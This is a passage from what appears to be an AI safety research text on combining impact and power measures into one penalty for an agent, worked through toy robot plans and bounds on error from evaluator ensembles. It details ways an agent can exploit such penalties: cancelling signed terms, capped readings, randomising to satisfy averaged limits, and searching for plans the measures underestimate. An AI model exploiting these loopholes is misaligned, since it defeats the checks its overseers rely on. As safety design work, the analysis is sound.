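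Turner has resisted the idea that attainable utility is a variant of RR. To use RR in the real world, someone has to divide the world into states and decide how much each matters, whereas attainable utility requires only predictions of what the agent will observe. In one of his examples, a choice leaves part of a wall permanently yellow. RR counts every state with a bare wall as lost, so the penalty can be as large as for breaking a vase. If the auxiliary goals are about seeing certain colours, the agent can look at another wall, so its attainable scores hardly change. One reply is that a designer could describe states more coarsely, so that a room with a yellow patch and one without count as the same state. RR would not penalise the paint either in that case. On this view, the two measures disagree because they use different lists of goals, and the designer can change either list.

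### When empowerment is a count of reachable states

Empowerment looks less like the other two because its definition doesn't mention goals. But in a deterministic world, as Salge and colleagues show, it is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. The actions settle the outcome, so no uncertainty remains once we know them, and the agent transmits the most information by making every reachable outcome equally likely. If the sensor shows the full state,

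Emp(s) = log₂(number of states the agent can reach from s in n steps)

Undiscounted RR uses the same kind of yes-or-no facts about which states are reachable, but with no limit on the number of steps. It checks each state to see whether it is reachable from the baseline but not from the current state, then adds up the losses. An empowerment penalty counts the states reachable from each and compares the totals, so it misses SWAP, in which the robot loses four states and gains four others.

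In a 100-square maze described by Salge and colleagues, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable squares. Squares with high empowerment tend to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covers only five steps. This can't hold in every environment, because something just beyond the fifth step could completely change what the agent can reach. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere. Undiscounted RR would also give a penalty of zero for every move in this maze, since the agent can always go back.

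Randomness weakens the connection between empowerment and attainable utility. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) gave every state an independent random reward and asked how well an agent would do on average if it could pick the best of its available behaviours after seeing the rewards. For worlds with a finite number of states, they proved that this average is at least a fixed fraction of the agent's empowerment. High empowerment therefore guarantees some attainable utility on random goals, but this is only a lower bound, and a state with more empowerment can still offer less attainable utility.

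An invented example shows how this can happen. A robot in one room has two buttons, each of which reliably opens its own door. In another room it has three buttons, and each opens the intended door 85% of the time and each of the other two doors 7.5% of the time. Empowerment is 1 bit in the two-button room and 0.83 bits in the three-button room. If the reward behind each door is a random number between 0 and 1, attainable utility (the reward the robot can expect) is 0.67 with two buttons and 0.69 with three, so the two measures rank the rooms in opposite orders.

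The gap can be much wider when only some states matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot policy blocks all her goals but lets her flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with them. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so she has eight options per step and 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. The other policy freezes the switches and lets her reach any of her goals, but gives her only 3.70 bits, less than half as much.

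The paper also measured how often the two kinds of power agree in less contrived cases. It generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by how likely a person was to attain her goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Unrelated measures would agree on about half. The set-up favoured agreement, since every outcome was also a possible goal and there were no useless switches. So empowerment contains some information that goal attainment lacks, but much less than an unrelated measure would.

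The choice of sensor can also make empowerment differ from reachability. If the sensor leaves out the box, empowerment misses the agent's control over the box. Salge and colleagues imagine a sensor that shows too much, because it records every action the agent has taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so a robot with five actions and five steps has 11.6 bits of empowerment wherever it is, even locked in a cupboard. A penalty on changes in empowerment would therefore always be zero. RR and attainable utility would avoid this problem as long as their states and rewards left out the record of past actions.

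### Average power and resources

Turner and colleagues' POWER formula, which averages optimal value over many reward functions, connects these measures. If an agent can reach n states in one step and stay in any of them, its POWER under independent random rewards between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1), the average of the best of n draws. Its empowerment is log₂ n. Both depend only on n and increase with it.

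POWER takes into account how well the agent can use its options. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it has to come straight back. With γ close to 1, its POWER is about 0.58, compared with 0.67 if it could stay in either state. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the agent can end up in either of two states.

The table below shows how closely the measures follow one another across the five plans. It leaves out CAREFUL and HELPER, whose entries are all zero. The last column uses the average over a very large number of random rewards instead of the designer's three chosen ones. All changes are absolute.

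| Plan | States lost | States gained | Share of the eight states lost | Change in empowerment (bits) | Change in POWER | Mean change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| SWAP | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.068 |
| GRAB | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

BREAK leaves the robot with four states instead of eight, so POWER falls from 8/9 to 4/5. GRAB leaves it with sixteen, so POWER rises to 16/17. Attainable utility changes by the same amounts, because BREAK never improves the robot's prospects on any goal and GRAB never worsens them. SWAP helps with some goals and hurts with others. These gains and losses cancel in POWER, which averages over the goals before the comparison, but not in attainable utility, which averages the size of each change.

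The 0.068 is the average gap between the best of the old eight states and the best of the new eight. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger minus their sum. The larger is the best of all twelve states in the two sets, which averages 12/13, and each best of eight averages 8/9, so the average gap is 2 × 12/13 − 2 × 8/9.

We can calculate all the other columns from the number of states the robot loses and the number it gains, so the four measures on the right contain at most two independent pieces of information in this world. Real worlds have noise, distances and states of unequal importance, which would make the measures less redundant.

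A resource count isn't a function of the same two numbers, but it often rises with them. For example, in one of Ji and colleagues' test worlds, an agent starts in a hallway with a key at the top that gives it access to areas that are otherwise closed. An agent that maximises empowerment picks up the key and then goes to the middle of the enlarged space. Picking up the key immediately raises the resource count, and it raises empowerment by making more states reachable, but a spare copy would raise only the count.

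POWER also depends on which goals the average includes. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the probability is on a single reward function that gives reward only in one particular state, that state has the highest possible POWER even if the agent can never leave it. Averaging over many goals doesn't remove the designer's judgement, because the designer still chooses the distribution.

### Why a few random goals may be enough

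In Turner and colleagues' earlier experiments, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner's explanation is that most goals depend on the same opportunities. An agent that wants to see as much blue as possible and one that wants to stack boxes both need to stay switched on and be able to move around, and money would help both. If an agent loses one of these opportunities, or gains much more of it, its best attainable score changes for nearly every goal. A random list of goals should therefore be enough to detect large changes in power, even if none of the goals relates to what people want.

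The argument works best for the changes that worry safety researchers most. Suppose a plan leaves a robot with only one of its eight reachable states. A random reward has a 7/8 chance of detecting this, because it fails only when the remaining state is the one with the highest reward. Two independent rewards both miss the change with probability 1/64. But if a plan removes one state in a thousand, it would take 693 random rewards to have an even chance of detecting the loss, however important that state is.

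If Turner is right, one measure may provide most of the benefit of a combined penalty. In the table above, attainable utility with many random rewards is above zero for every plan that any other measure registers. Adding empowerment changes the relative size of the penalties, because empowerment penalises BREAK and GRAB equally while attainable utility penalises GRAB less. But the designer could get the same result by giving gains more weight in the attainable utility formula.

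Further measures of the same kind therefore add little. When attainable scores rise and fall together, a sixth random goal is mostly redundant with the first five, and so is an empowerment term that counts the same reachable states. If attainable utility, RR and empowerment are all close to zero, all three may reflect a single fact about the robot's options, though a designer might take them as three separate assurances that a plan is safe. The more closely the measures' errors are correlated, the less averaging the measures reduces error.

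### Where the measures do differ

The measures don't overlap completely, and some of the differences are important enough to justify a combined penalty. The clearest difference is in how they treat gains and losses. RR with its usual f penalises only the loss of options, as in BREAK, while a resource count can be set to penalise only acquisitions, as in GRAB. Separate terms would also let the designer penalise gains more heavily than losses, which the absolute value doesn't allow.

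SWAP shows that the measures also differ in whether they depend on how many options an agent has or on which ones. This is a reason to include RR or attainable utility alongside empowerment. There is less reason to add empowerment to a penalty that already includes both RR and attainable utility, at least in a deterministic world where the sensor shows everything.

The largest difference is between measures of an agent and measures of the world. Attainable utility, RR, empowerment and POWER are all *indexical*, meaning that they depend on what one particular agent can do. Naiff and Goel apply the term to attainable utility and reachability. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts is not indexical, because a fact such as the air pressure in Dhaka is the same whichever agent is being measured. If the list includes whether the cat is alive, it registers the cat's death even when the robot's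 options stay the same. Adding another indexical measure would not register the death in that case.

A resource count can belong to either group. If it covers only the keys in the robot's hands, it is indexical and gives zero for HELPER. If it covers all the keys missing from the rack, it gives five whichever robot has taken them. The count can also come from records that people keep, such as bank statements and access logs. The other measures usually depend on the agent's own estimates of what it could do, so one mistake in its model of the world could distort all of them. A count from outside records wouldn't share that mistake, although the agent might still tamper with the records. The resource count may therefore add the most to the other three measures, even though it is the crudest of the four.

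None of these differences separates good effects from bad ones, and Lindner and colleagues argue that a deviation measure still needs a way to do so. An agent that cures a disease may change as many attainable scores as one that spreads it, and adding more measures of power won't help the designer tell which has happened.

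## Turning several measures into one penalty

A designer who uses several measures still has to reach one decision about each plan. This takes four steps: putting the readings on one scale, choosing which direction of change counts, combining the results and setting λ. A poor choice at any step can undo the benefit of the extra measures.

To illustrate this, we can assign invented task rewards to the five plans from the earlier tables. CAREFUL earns 1.0, BREAK and SWAP earn 1.4 each, GRAB and HELPER earn 1.9 each, and waiting earns nothing. HELPER scores zero on all four measures, so its penalty is zero however the designer combines them. It therefore beats CAREFUL at every λ, and the comparisons below leave it out unless stated otherwise.

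### Putting the readings on one scale

With a single measure, λ can also convert units, as Lindner and colleagues note, but one λ can't do this for four measures in different units. Attainable utility is in units of reward, relative reachability (RR) is a share of states, empowerment is in bits, and a resource count is in whatever units the designer picked. Someone has to decide, for example, how large a change in the number of keys is as bad as a one-bit change in empowerment. In *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts about agents that aim for a target range instead of a maximum, Heitzig (2024) points out that a designer who adds up several safety measures has to justify these conversion factors.

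The designer could divide the change in each measure by that measure's baseline value, as attainable utility preservation does with SCALE, but this fails when the baseline is zero, as it is for a robot that starts with no keys. Dividing by the largest possible change puts every reading between 0 and 1, but the scale then depends on extremes that may never occur. The designer could also divide by how much each measure varies among ordinary harmless plans, though a measure that never varies among them would need another scale. Or the designer could choose a change in each measure so that all the chosen changes seem equally serious, and count each as 1.

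The example uses the last option. Attainable utility and RR stay as they are, one bit of empowerment counts as 1, and the designer divides the number of keys by 5. A different scale can change the result. Suppose the designer measured empowerment as a share of the 4 bits possible in this world, and keys as a share of the fifty in the whole street. GRAB's readings would fall from 1 to 0.25 for empowerment and from 1 to 0.1 for keys, both below its attainable utility reading of 1/3. If the penalty is the highest reading, the two measures that were best at detecting GRAB would then have no effect on its penalty.

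It is safer to fix the scale before the agent starts. If the scale grows with the agent's abilities, an agent that doubles what it can attain also halves the penalty for later changes of the same size. Capping the readings at 1 is risky too. If taking five keys brings a reading to the cap, a robot could then take the other forty-five without adding to the penalty.

### Choosing which changes count

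Let Δⱼ be the change in measure j from the baseline. The designer can turn it into a reading with separate weights for gains and losses:

xⱼ = [aⱼ · max(Δⱼ, 0) + bⱼ · max(−Δⱼ, 0)] / scaleⱼ

If a and b are both 1, this is the absolute change. If b is 0, only gains count, which might suit a key count, since there is no need to penalize the robot for giving keys back. RR already measures losses, so it needs no weights.

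The penalty can become negative if a designer uses the signed change, which means setting b to −1. A designer might do this because a robot that loses power looks less dangerous. BREAK lowers attainable utility by 1/3 and empowerment by 1, while its RR reading is 0.5, so its mean penalty would be −0.208. This would reward the robot for breaking the vase, and a higher λ would increase the reward.

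Signed terms also let the robot offset a gain on one measure with a loss on another. Suppose it carries out BREAK and also takes five keys to a building that isn't in its model. The gain of 1 on the key count cancels the loss of 1 on empowerment, so the mean penalty is 0.042, compared with 0.708 using absolute changes. The designer has to take the absolute values before averaging the changes, because the absolute value of the signed mean would still be 0.042.

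Counting only gains for every measure except RR avoids negative penalties, but it makes the combined penalty much less sensitive to damage. BREAK's mean penalty would be 0.125, compared with 0.458 when all changes count. The rest of the example therefore uses absolute changes.

### Five rules for combining the readings

Once the m readings are on one scale, the designer can combine them in several ways.

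- The *weighted mean* is R = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where the weights add up to 1.
- The *maximum* is R = max xⱼ, so only the highest reading counts.
- The *mean plus a charge for disagreement* is R = mean + κ · SD. SD is the standard deviation of the readings, and κ determines how much the designer charges for it.
- *Separate limits* do not produce a penalty at all. The designer sets a limit cⱼ for each measure, and the robot may use a plan only if xⱼ ≤ cⱼ for every j. It then takes the permitted plan with the highest task reward.
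- *Ordered thresholds* also rule plans out. The designer ranks the measures, discards the plans that do badly on the first, then discards those of the remaining plans that do badly on the second, and so on.

The table below compares the first two rules, with equal weights in the mean. The last two columns give the task reward minus the penalty when λ is 1.

| Plan | Task reward | Mean reading | Highest reading | Score with the mean | Score with the maximum |
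|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAREFUL | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| BREAK | 1.4 | 0.458 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| SWAP | 1.4 | 0.208 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.9 |
| GRAB | 1.9 | 0.583 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.9 |

A robot with the mean penalty chooses GRAB, and one with the maximum penalty chooses CAREFUL. The robot chooses CAREFUL only if λ is above about 1.92 with the mean, or above 0.9 with the maximum.

Three of the measures would fail on their own at any λ, because RR is zero for GRAB, empowerment is zero for SWAP, and the key count is zero for both BREAK and SWAP. Attainable utility alone works if λ is above 2.7. Such a high λ does no harm in this example, because CAREFUL has a penalty of zero, but it could keep the robot from useful plans that do change something. The result also depends on the choice of auxiliary rewards. With rewards for states 1, 2 and 3, attainable utility would penalize none of the plans.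 The combined penalty protects the designer against such a bad choice, because with those rewards the mean of all four measures would still lead to CAREFUL if λ is above 3.2, and the maximum would still need only a λ above 0.9.

### How a mean dilutes a warning

The mean needs a higher λ because it averages a high reading on only one or two measures with low readings on the rest. If one of m measures has a reading of x and the others are zero, the mean is x/m. With ten measures, the designer needs a λ ten times as large to get the same penalty as with that measure alone.

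Adding a measure can therefore weaken the penalty for some plans. Without the key count, SWAP's mean penalty is 0.278, and λ has to be above 1.44 to make SWAP worse than CAREFUL. With the key count, which is zero for SWAP, the mean penalty falls to 0.208 and the required λ rises to 1.92. Summing the readings instead of averaging them avoids this, because another term can't make the sum smaller.

Changing the weights only shifts the problem from one action to another. Attainable utility, RR and empowerment largely depend on the same facts about reachable states, so a designer might give the key count half the total weight and divide the other half among those three. This raises the penalty for GRAB to 0.722 but lowers the penalty for SWAP to 0.139, so λ has to be above 2.88.

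Penalizing disagreement is meant to deal with dilution, since the readings are spread out when only one measure is high. But the robot could then lower its penalty by doing more harm. Suppose κ is 1 and a plan's readings are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the penalty is 1.18. If the last reading rises to 1, the measures agree completely and the penalty falls to 1. The designer can prevent this by keeping κ at or below 1/√(m − 1), which is 0.577 for four measures. With κ at that limit, the penalties are 0.667 for BREAK, 0.333 for SWAP and 0.833 for GRAB, and λ has to be above 1.2.

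Heitzig borrows another compromise from economics, where a similar formula describes how a factory's output depends on its inputs:

R = 1 − (Σⱼ bⱼ(1 − xⱼ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights bⱼ add up to 1, and ρ controls how easily a low reading can make up for a high one. The formula gives the weighted mean when ρ is 1 and approaches the maximum as ρ goes towards minus infinity. When ρ is −1 and the weights are equal, the penalties are 1 for BREAK, 0.273 for SWAP and 1 for GRAB, and λ has to be above 1.47. But the readings have to stay between 0 and 1, so this rule requires the cap that lets a robot take more keys without added penalty.

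None of these formulas can correct a fault that all the measures share. Heitzig gives an example of a robot that has to bring home 14 apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The designer wants it to avoid extreme days and tries two measures. The first penalises the robot when the number of apples it still needs is far from the middle of the range it can still achieve, and the robot harvests 6, 6 and 2 apples and then rests. The second penalises large daily harvests, and the robot does nothing for four days and then harvests 2, 6 and 6. If the designer adds the two measures, the robot still harvests six apples on the first day, followed by 4, 2 and 1. Heitzig attributes this mainly to both measures, and therefore their sum, looking only one step ahead.

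### Trade-offs between people

The same problem arises when a designer measures people's power instead of the robot's, because the robot's actions affect many people. An average over a thousand people would hardly change if one of them were locked in a room. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which Heitzig wrote with Ram Potham, addresses this with a formula in which one person's gain can't easily offset another's loss.

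For each person h, they calculate X_h, which is roughly the number of different goals the person could reliably achieve. At any moment, the robot prefers situations with a higher value of

−Σₕ 1/X_h

This ranks situations in the same order as the formula from economics with ρ = −1 and equal weights, if we replace 1 − xⱼ with X_h. If a person has only two options and the robot takes one away, her term falls from −1/2 to −1, a loss of 1/2. For another person who already has at least two options, the term is at least −1/2 and always stays below zero, so the robot can't make up for her loss by giving that person more options, however many.

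The trade-offs are less strict when people have many options. If the robot takes one of a person's 20 options, it can make up for this by giving two more to someone else with 20, or five more to someone with 40. Heitzig and Potham also limit trade-offs over time by raising each moment's sum to an exponent η slightly above 1 before adding the results over time. The robot then prefers to keep total power steady rather than leave everyone with little now and much more later.

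They propose their formula as a goal for a robot to maximise, not as a penalty. In their gridworld experiment, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way. There was only one person, so the experiment didn't test trade-offs between people. The formula is also harder to justify for combining several measures than for combining several people's power, because every person has a claim to keep some power, while a high reading on one measure may be a mistake.

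### The cost of false alarms

So far, CAREFUL has scored zero on every measure, which makes the maximum look better than it is, because useful plans usually change something. The robot that fetched a key to let someone through would have raised a key count, and opening the door would probably have changed the robot's own attainable utility and empowerment.

Suppose CAREFUL includes returning two spare keys to a neighbour, and the doors they fit are already open. While the robot carries the keys, its key reading is 0.4, though they give it no more power. The penalty must now be high enough to make the harmful plans worse than CAREFUL, but low enough to make CAREFUL better than waiting.

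| Rule | Penalty for CAREFUL | Penalty for SWAP | λ at which the robot chooses CAREFUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.208 | 3.7 to 10 |
| Formula from economics, ρ = −1 | 0.143 | 0.273 | 3.1 to 7.0 |
| Mean plus 0.577 × standard deviation | 0.200 | 0.333 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| Maximum | 0.400 | 0.500 | None |

With the maximum, the robot chooses GRAB when λ is below 1, chooses SWAP when λ is between 1 and 2.8, and waits when λ is above 2.8. The mean does best because averaging weakens false alarms as well as real ones. So a designer should prefer the maximum only if each measure rarely gives a harmless plan a high reading.

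Each added measure can add false alarms. If four measures each raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless plans, and these errors are independent, about 19% of harmless plans will set off at least one measure. With ten measures, about 40% will. If the measures all react to the same plans, the figure stays at 5%, but then they probably miss the same harmful plans too, so the extra measures add little detection.

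A false alarm can also push an agent towards a worse action. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a lot of harmless oxygen and another a small amount of toxic waste. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, and no value of λ corrects this, because the plant either stands idle or may release toxic waste.

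### Setting λ

A λ that works for one rule may be far too high or low for another, so a designer who changes the rule has to set λ again. When all the numbers are known, the λ at which one plan overtakes another is the difference in their task rewards divided by the difference in their penalties. In practice, nobody knows the measures' readings for every plan the robot might find.

Armstrong and Levinstein feared that a designer who lowers λ in steps might skip the range that works, so the width of that range matters. A designer who halves λ each time is sure to land in a range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end. In the table above, the mean and the formula from economics have such ranges. The mean plus standard deviation does not, and a designer who starts at 11 would skip the working range by going from 5.5, where the robot waits, to 2.75, where it chooses SWAP. *Calibrating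 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ to the harm observed while the agent runs instead of keeping it fixed.

### Separate limits

A limit can lead to plans that no λ would. In the earlier example of the robot leaving the house, the cruder measure gave the door an impact of 4.5 and the window 5, and the robot did not use the door at any λ. A limit of 4.7 rules out the window, so the robot uses the door.

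Limits also don't depend on how much the robot could gain. If GRAB earned 50 instead of 1.9, the maximum would need a λ above 49 to rank it below the original CAREFUL. A limit of 0.4 on each measure would exclude GRAB whatever it earned. It would also exclude BREAK and SWAP but still permit CAREFUL with its two spare keys.

The best argument for using many measures applies when each measure has its own limit. A new limit can remove plans from the permitted set but can never add one, so the worst permitted plan can't get worse. This is true even if the new measure is poor or largely repeats an old one. Taking a mean doesn't guarantee this, as the fall in SWAP's penalty shows.

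The argument doesn't guarantee that the robot's choice will be better. Suppose the only limit is 0.5 on empowerment, and both CAREFUL and SWAP meet it. CAREFUL now earns 1.5 and SWAP earns 1.4, so the robot chooses CAREFUL. If the designer adds a limit of one key, that rules out CAREFUL, the harmless plan, and the robot chooses SWAP instead.

It also assumes that the designer leaves the old limits in place. Suppose a designer uses attainable utility, RR and empowerment with a limit of 0.1 on each, and then adds a key count with the same limit. The new limit blocks CAREFUL, so the designer raises all four limits to 0.4 to make the robot useful again. The robot may now lose states 5, 6 and 7 and gain three others. That plan has readings of 0.33, 0.375, 0 and 0 on the four measures, so the original three limits of 0.1 would have excluded it. Raising only the limit on keys would have avoided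 the problem.

Another mistake is to apply the limits only to average readings. If a robot may choose at random, a limit of 0.4 on each average reading lets it use GRAB with probability 0.4 and SWAP with probability 0.6. All four averages are within the limit, and the expected task reward is 1.6, so the robot never needs CAREFUL. A designer can prevent this by applying the limits to every plan the robot might carry out.

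*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose task is defined entirely by limits, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The designer lists the quantities that matter and specifies an *aspiration set*, the range of acceptable expected totals. The agent never adds the quantities into a single score, so the designer has to build any trade-off between them into the set. The designer can also include events among the quantities, setting a minimum probability for desirable events and a maximum for harmful ones. This avoids the problem with averages, because good outcomes can't offset even a small chance of disaster.

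The agent needs a model of its environment in which it can never return to a state it has left. For d quantities, it first finds d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals form the corners of a region, which is a triangle when there are two quantities. The agent can reach any point in the region by mixing these policies. At each step, it picks one action freely and others that would move the expected totals towards each corner. It then chooses among these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals within the aspiration set. If the model is correct and the region overlaps the aspiration set, the agent is guaranteed to succeed.

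Applying thresholds in order takes more care than setting separate limits. If each measure has a fixed threshold, the order makes no difference, because a plan has to pass them all. But Heitzig's version uses relative thresholds. Each stage keeps the plans whose reading on that stage's measure is no more than a tenth of the way from the lowest remaining reading to the highest. At least one plan always survives, even if all of them are harmful, and which plans survive can depend on the order. Suppose the robot has to carry out one of the four plans, and CAREFUL includes the two spare keys. If RR comes first and the key count second, only CAREFUL survives. If the key count comes first, it eliminates CAREFUL and GRAB, and only SWAP remains after the other measures.

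### Leaving part of the choice to chance

Heitzig warns that a designer who combines many safety measures may still have forgotten something, so an agent shouldn't strictly minimise the combined result. Dima and colleagues take the same view. Their agent can use its free choice of action to favour safer actions, with probabilities given by

π(a) ∝ exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ(a))

Here gⱼ(a) is the reading of safety measure j for action a, αⱼ is the measure's weight, and β controls how strongly the agent prefers low readings. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose any available action. When β is large, it almost always chooses the action with the lowest weighted total of readings.

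One of their suggested measures, the *disordering potential* of a state, captures unpredictable effects that empowerment misses. It is the greatest unpredictability, measured as entropy, that the agent could cause in the future course of events. For example, the robot that can light a match or leave it alone has only 1 bit of empowerment. If the fire would spread in one of eight equally likely ways, the disordering potential is log₂(8 + 1), or 3.17 bits. Dima and colleagues didn't test whether this or any other combination of safety measures makes the agent safer.

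Suppose the robot only needs a task reward of at least 1.0, which all five plans provide. It chooses among them at random, with probabilities set by their mean readings and β = 10. It chooses CAREFUL and HELPER with a probability of 47% each, and SWAP with a probability of 6%. A robot that maximised its reward minus a penalty would always choose HELPER. The random choice reduces the risk of choosing HELPER because the robot gains nothing from HELPER's higher task reward.

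But the random choice also lets through plans that the measures had correctly flagged. Without HELPER, the robot would choose one of the three harmful plans about 12% of the time, and over ten such decisions it would have a 28% chance of never choosing one. A designer can reduce this risk by applying separate limits first, then choosing randomly among the remaining plans. With limits of 0.4, only CAREFUL and HELPER remain, and the robot is equally likely to choose either.

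## How much exploitable error averaging removes

The robot in the earlier example had only five plans to choose from. A real agent might compare thousands, and each measure would be wrong about some of them. Since plans with low readings get a smaller penalty, the agent will tend to pick one whose power the measures underestimate. Averaging several measures reduces this error by an amount that depends on whether the measures are wrong in the same way about the same plans and on how many plans the agent compares.

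The most relevant theory comes from research on grading language models' answers. Developers often train a language model to give answers that score well with a *reward model* (a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a *judge* (a language model that grades answers). The model being trained can learn to exploit mistakes in the grading, so some developers average the scores of several graders. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out how much this helps when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The paper does not study impact penalties, so applying its results to power measures is an inference.

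### A model of the errors

In their model, judge j gives answer a the score

rⱼ(a) = q(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a)

Here q(a) is the true quality of the answer. The offset bⱼ is the same for every answer to a given question, and the error eⱼ(a) varies from answer to answer. A judge with a large offset scores all the answers higher by the same amount, so of these two terms only the error can affect which answer wins.

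For power, let p(a) be the true size of the change in power that plan a brings about. If the measures are on one scale, measure j gives the reading

xⱼ(a) = p(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a)

With judges, the danger is a positive error. With power measures it is a negative one, because the plan then looks less powerful than it is. If the penalty is the mean of J readings, the agent's score for a plan is

u(a) − λp(a) − λb̄ − λē(a)

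where b̄ and ē are the averages of the offsets and errors. The designer wants the agent to maximise the first two terms, but each unit by which the measures underestimate a plan's power adds λ to its score. Raising λ doesn't help with this, because it multiplies the error as well as the true power.

### The error that remains after averaging

Suppose each measure's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two measures is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ² on average. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean:

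Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If the errors are independent, the variance of the average error is σ²/J, so four measures cut the variance to a quarter. If the errors are identical, it stays at σ² however many measures the designer adds. If they are partly correlated, adding measures lowers the variance towards ρσ², the *common error*, but never below it.

The *effective number of measures* is the number of independent measures that would reduce the variance by the same amount:

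J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With four measures, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the mean error is 0.625 and the effective number is 1.6. Using eight measures raises the effective number only to 1.78, and no number of measures would raise it above 2.

An average correlation of 0.5 can hide large differences between pairs. Suppose the errors of attainable utility, relative reachability and empowerment have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and 0.2 with the error of the resource count. The average over the six pairs is still 0.5, so the plain mean of all four measures still has an error variance of 0.625. Averaging just one of the three similar measures with the resource count gives a variance of 0.6. Two measures are slightly better than four here because the plain mean of four gives three quarters of the weight to measures whose errors are highly correlated.

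The designer could also keep all four measures and give the resource count half the weight, which lowers the variance to 0.567. The best possible weights would lower it to 0.564. But a weighting that reduces the average error over many plans can increase the error for a particular harmful plan, as it did for SWAP when keys had half the weight.

These correlations are invented. No one seems to have measured how the errors of the four power measures are correlated.

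### The cost of a longer search

The variance describes a typical plan, but the agent doesn't pick a typical plan. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the measures badly underestimate. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this effect. Let zₖ = −ē(aₖ) be the amount by which the mean reading underestimates plan k, leaving out the offset. They assume that the errors average zero over the plans and are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that for some v and every number t,

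E[exp(t·zₖ)] ≤ exp(t²v/2)

Roughly, large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. If the errors are normal, v is the variance of the mean error.

The proof is short. For any positive t, exp(t·max zₖ) is one of the K terms exp(t·zₖ), so it can't be larger than their sum. Its expected value is therefore at most K·exp(t²v/2). Taking natural logarithms and dividing by t gives

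E[max zₖ] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max zₖ] ≤ √(2v log K)

The agent's chosen plan can't be underestimated by more than the most underestimated of the K plans, so the same bound applies to it. On average, its true score, u − λp, is at most 2λ√(2v log K) below the best available score.

For one measure with σ = 1 and 32 plans, the bound is 2.63. Averaging four measures with ρ = 0.5 lowers it to 2.08, but it returns to 2.63 when the agent compares 256 plans and reaches 4.16 at a million. In general, the average of several measures has the same bound at K^J_eff plans as one measure has at K plans. The correlation therefore matters a lot, as the table shows for four measures with σ = 1.

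| Correlation between errors | Effective number | Plans needed to reach a bound of 2.63 | Bound at one million plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 2.63 |
| 0.25 | 2.29 | about 2,760 | 3.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 256 | 4.16 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | about 71 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 5.26 |

If the errors were independent, averaging four measures would let the agent search about a million plans at the same risk as searching 32 plans with one measure. At a correlation of 0.5, it could search only 256. But the bound grows slowly, only doubling between 32 plans and a million, so a longer search alone isn't disastrous if the assumptions hold.

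The actual error is often well below the bound. If the plans' errors are independent and normal, the largest error gets proportionally closer to the bound as K grows. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers, with up to 32 answers per question. The average largest error was at most 79% of the bound. The chosen answer's error was at most 56% of it, because part of a high score usually comes from real quality.

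The same happens with power. Suppose true power and the errors are normal with variance 1, true power is independent of the errors, and λ is so high that the agent picks the plan with the lowest reading out of 32. A single measure then underestimates the chosen plan's power by 1.46 on average. Using the mean of four measures with ρ = 0.5 reduces this to 1.01, which is useful but leaves about two thirds of the error.

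The proof allows the plans' errors to depend on one another, and the agent to use earlier readings to choose its next plan, as long as the next plan's error still averages zero and stays sub-Gaussian given everything the agent has seen. This condition is hard to meet. An agent that finds a plan with a surprisingly low reading may try small variations on it, and if the reading was low by mistake, the variations will probably have the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break the condition in this way, by moving a system towards answers on which the judges are unreliable.

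### Why the readings can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a designer cannot work out the size of the common error from the readings without further assumptions. Suppose all four measures give a plan a reading of 0.2. The plan's true power might be 0.2, with no error, or it might be 5, with every measure 4.8 too low.

The proof extends this to all plans at once. For any function h(a) that averages zero over the plans, we can add h(a) to each plan's true power and subtract it from every measure's error. This changes the common error but leaves every reading the same, so a designer can't calculate the common error or ρ from the readings. If attainable utility and empowerment rise and fall together, it could be because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way.

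Disagreement between the measures doesn't solve the problem. Split each error into a shared part c and an independent part uⱼ that belongs to one measure. The variance of the mean error is then Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement (the average squared distance of the readings from their mean) is

E[D] = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

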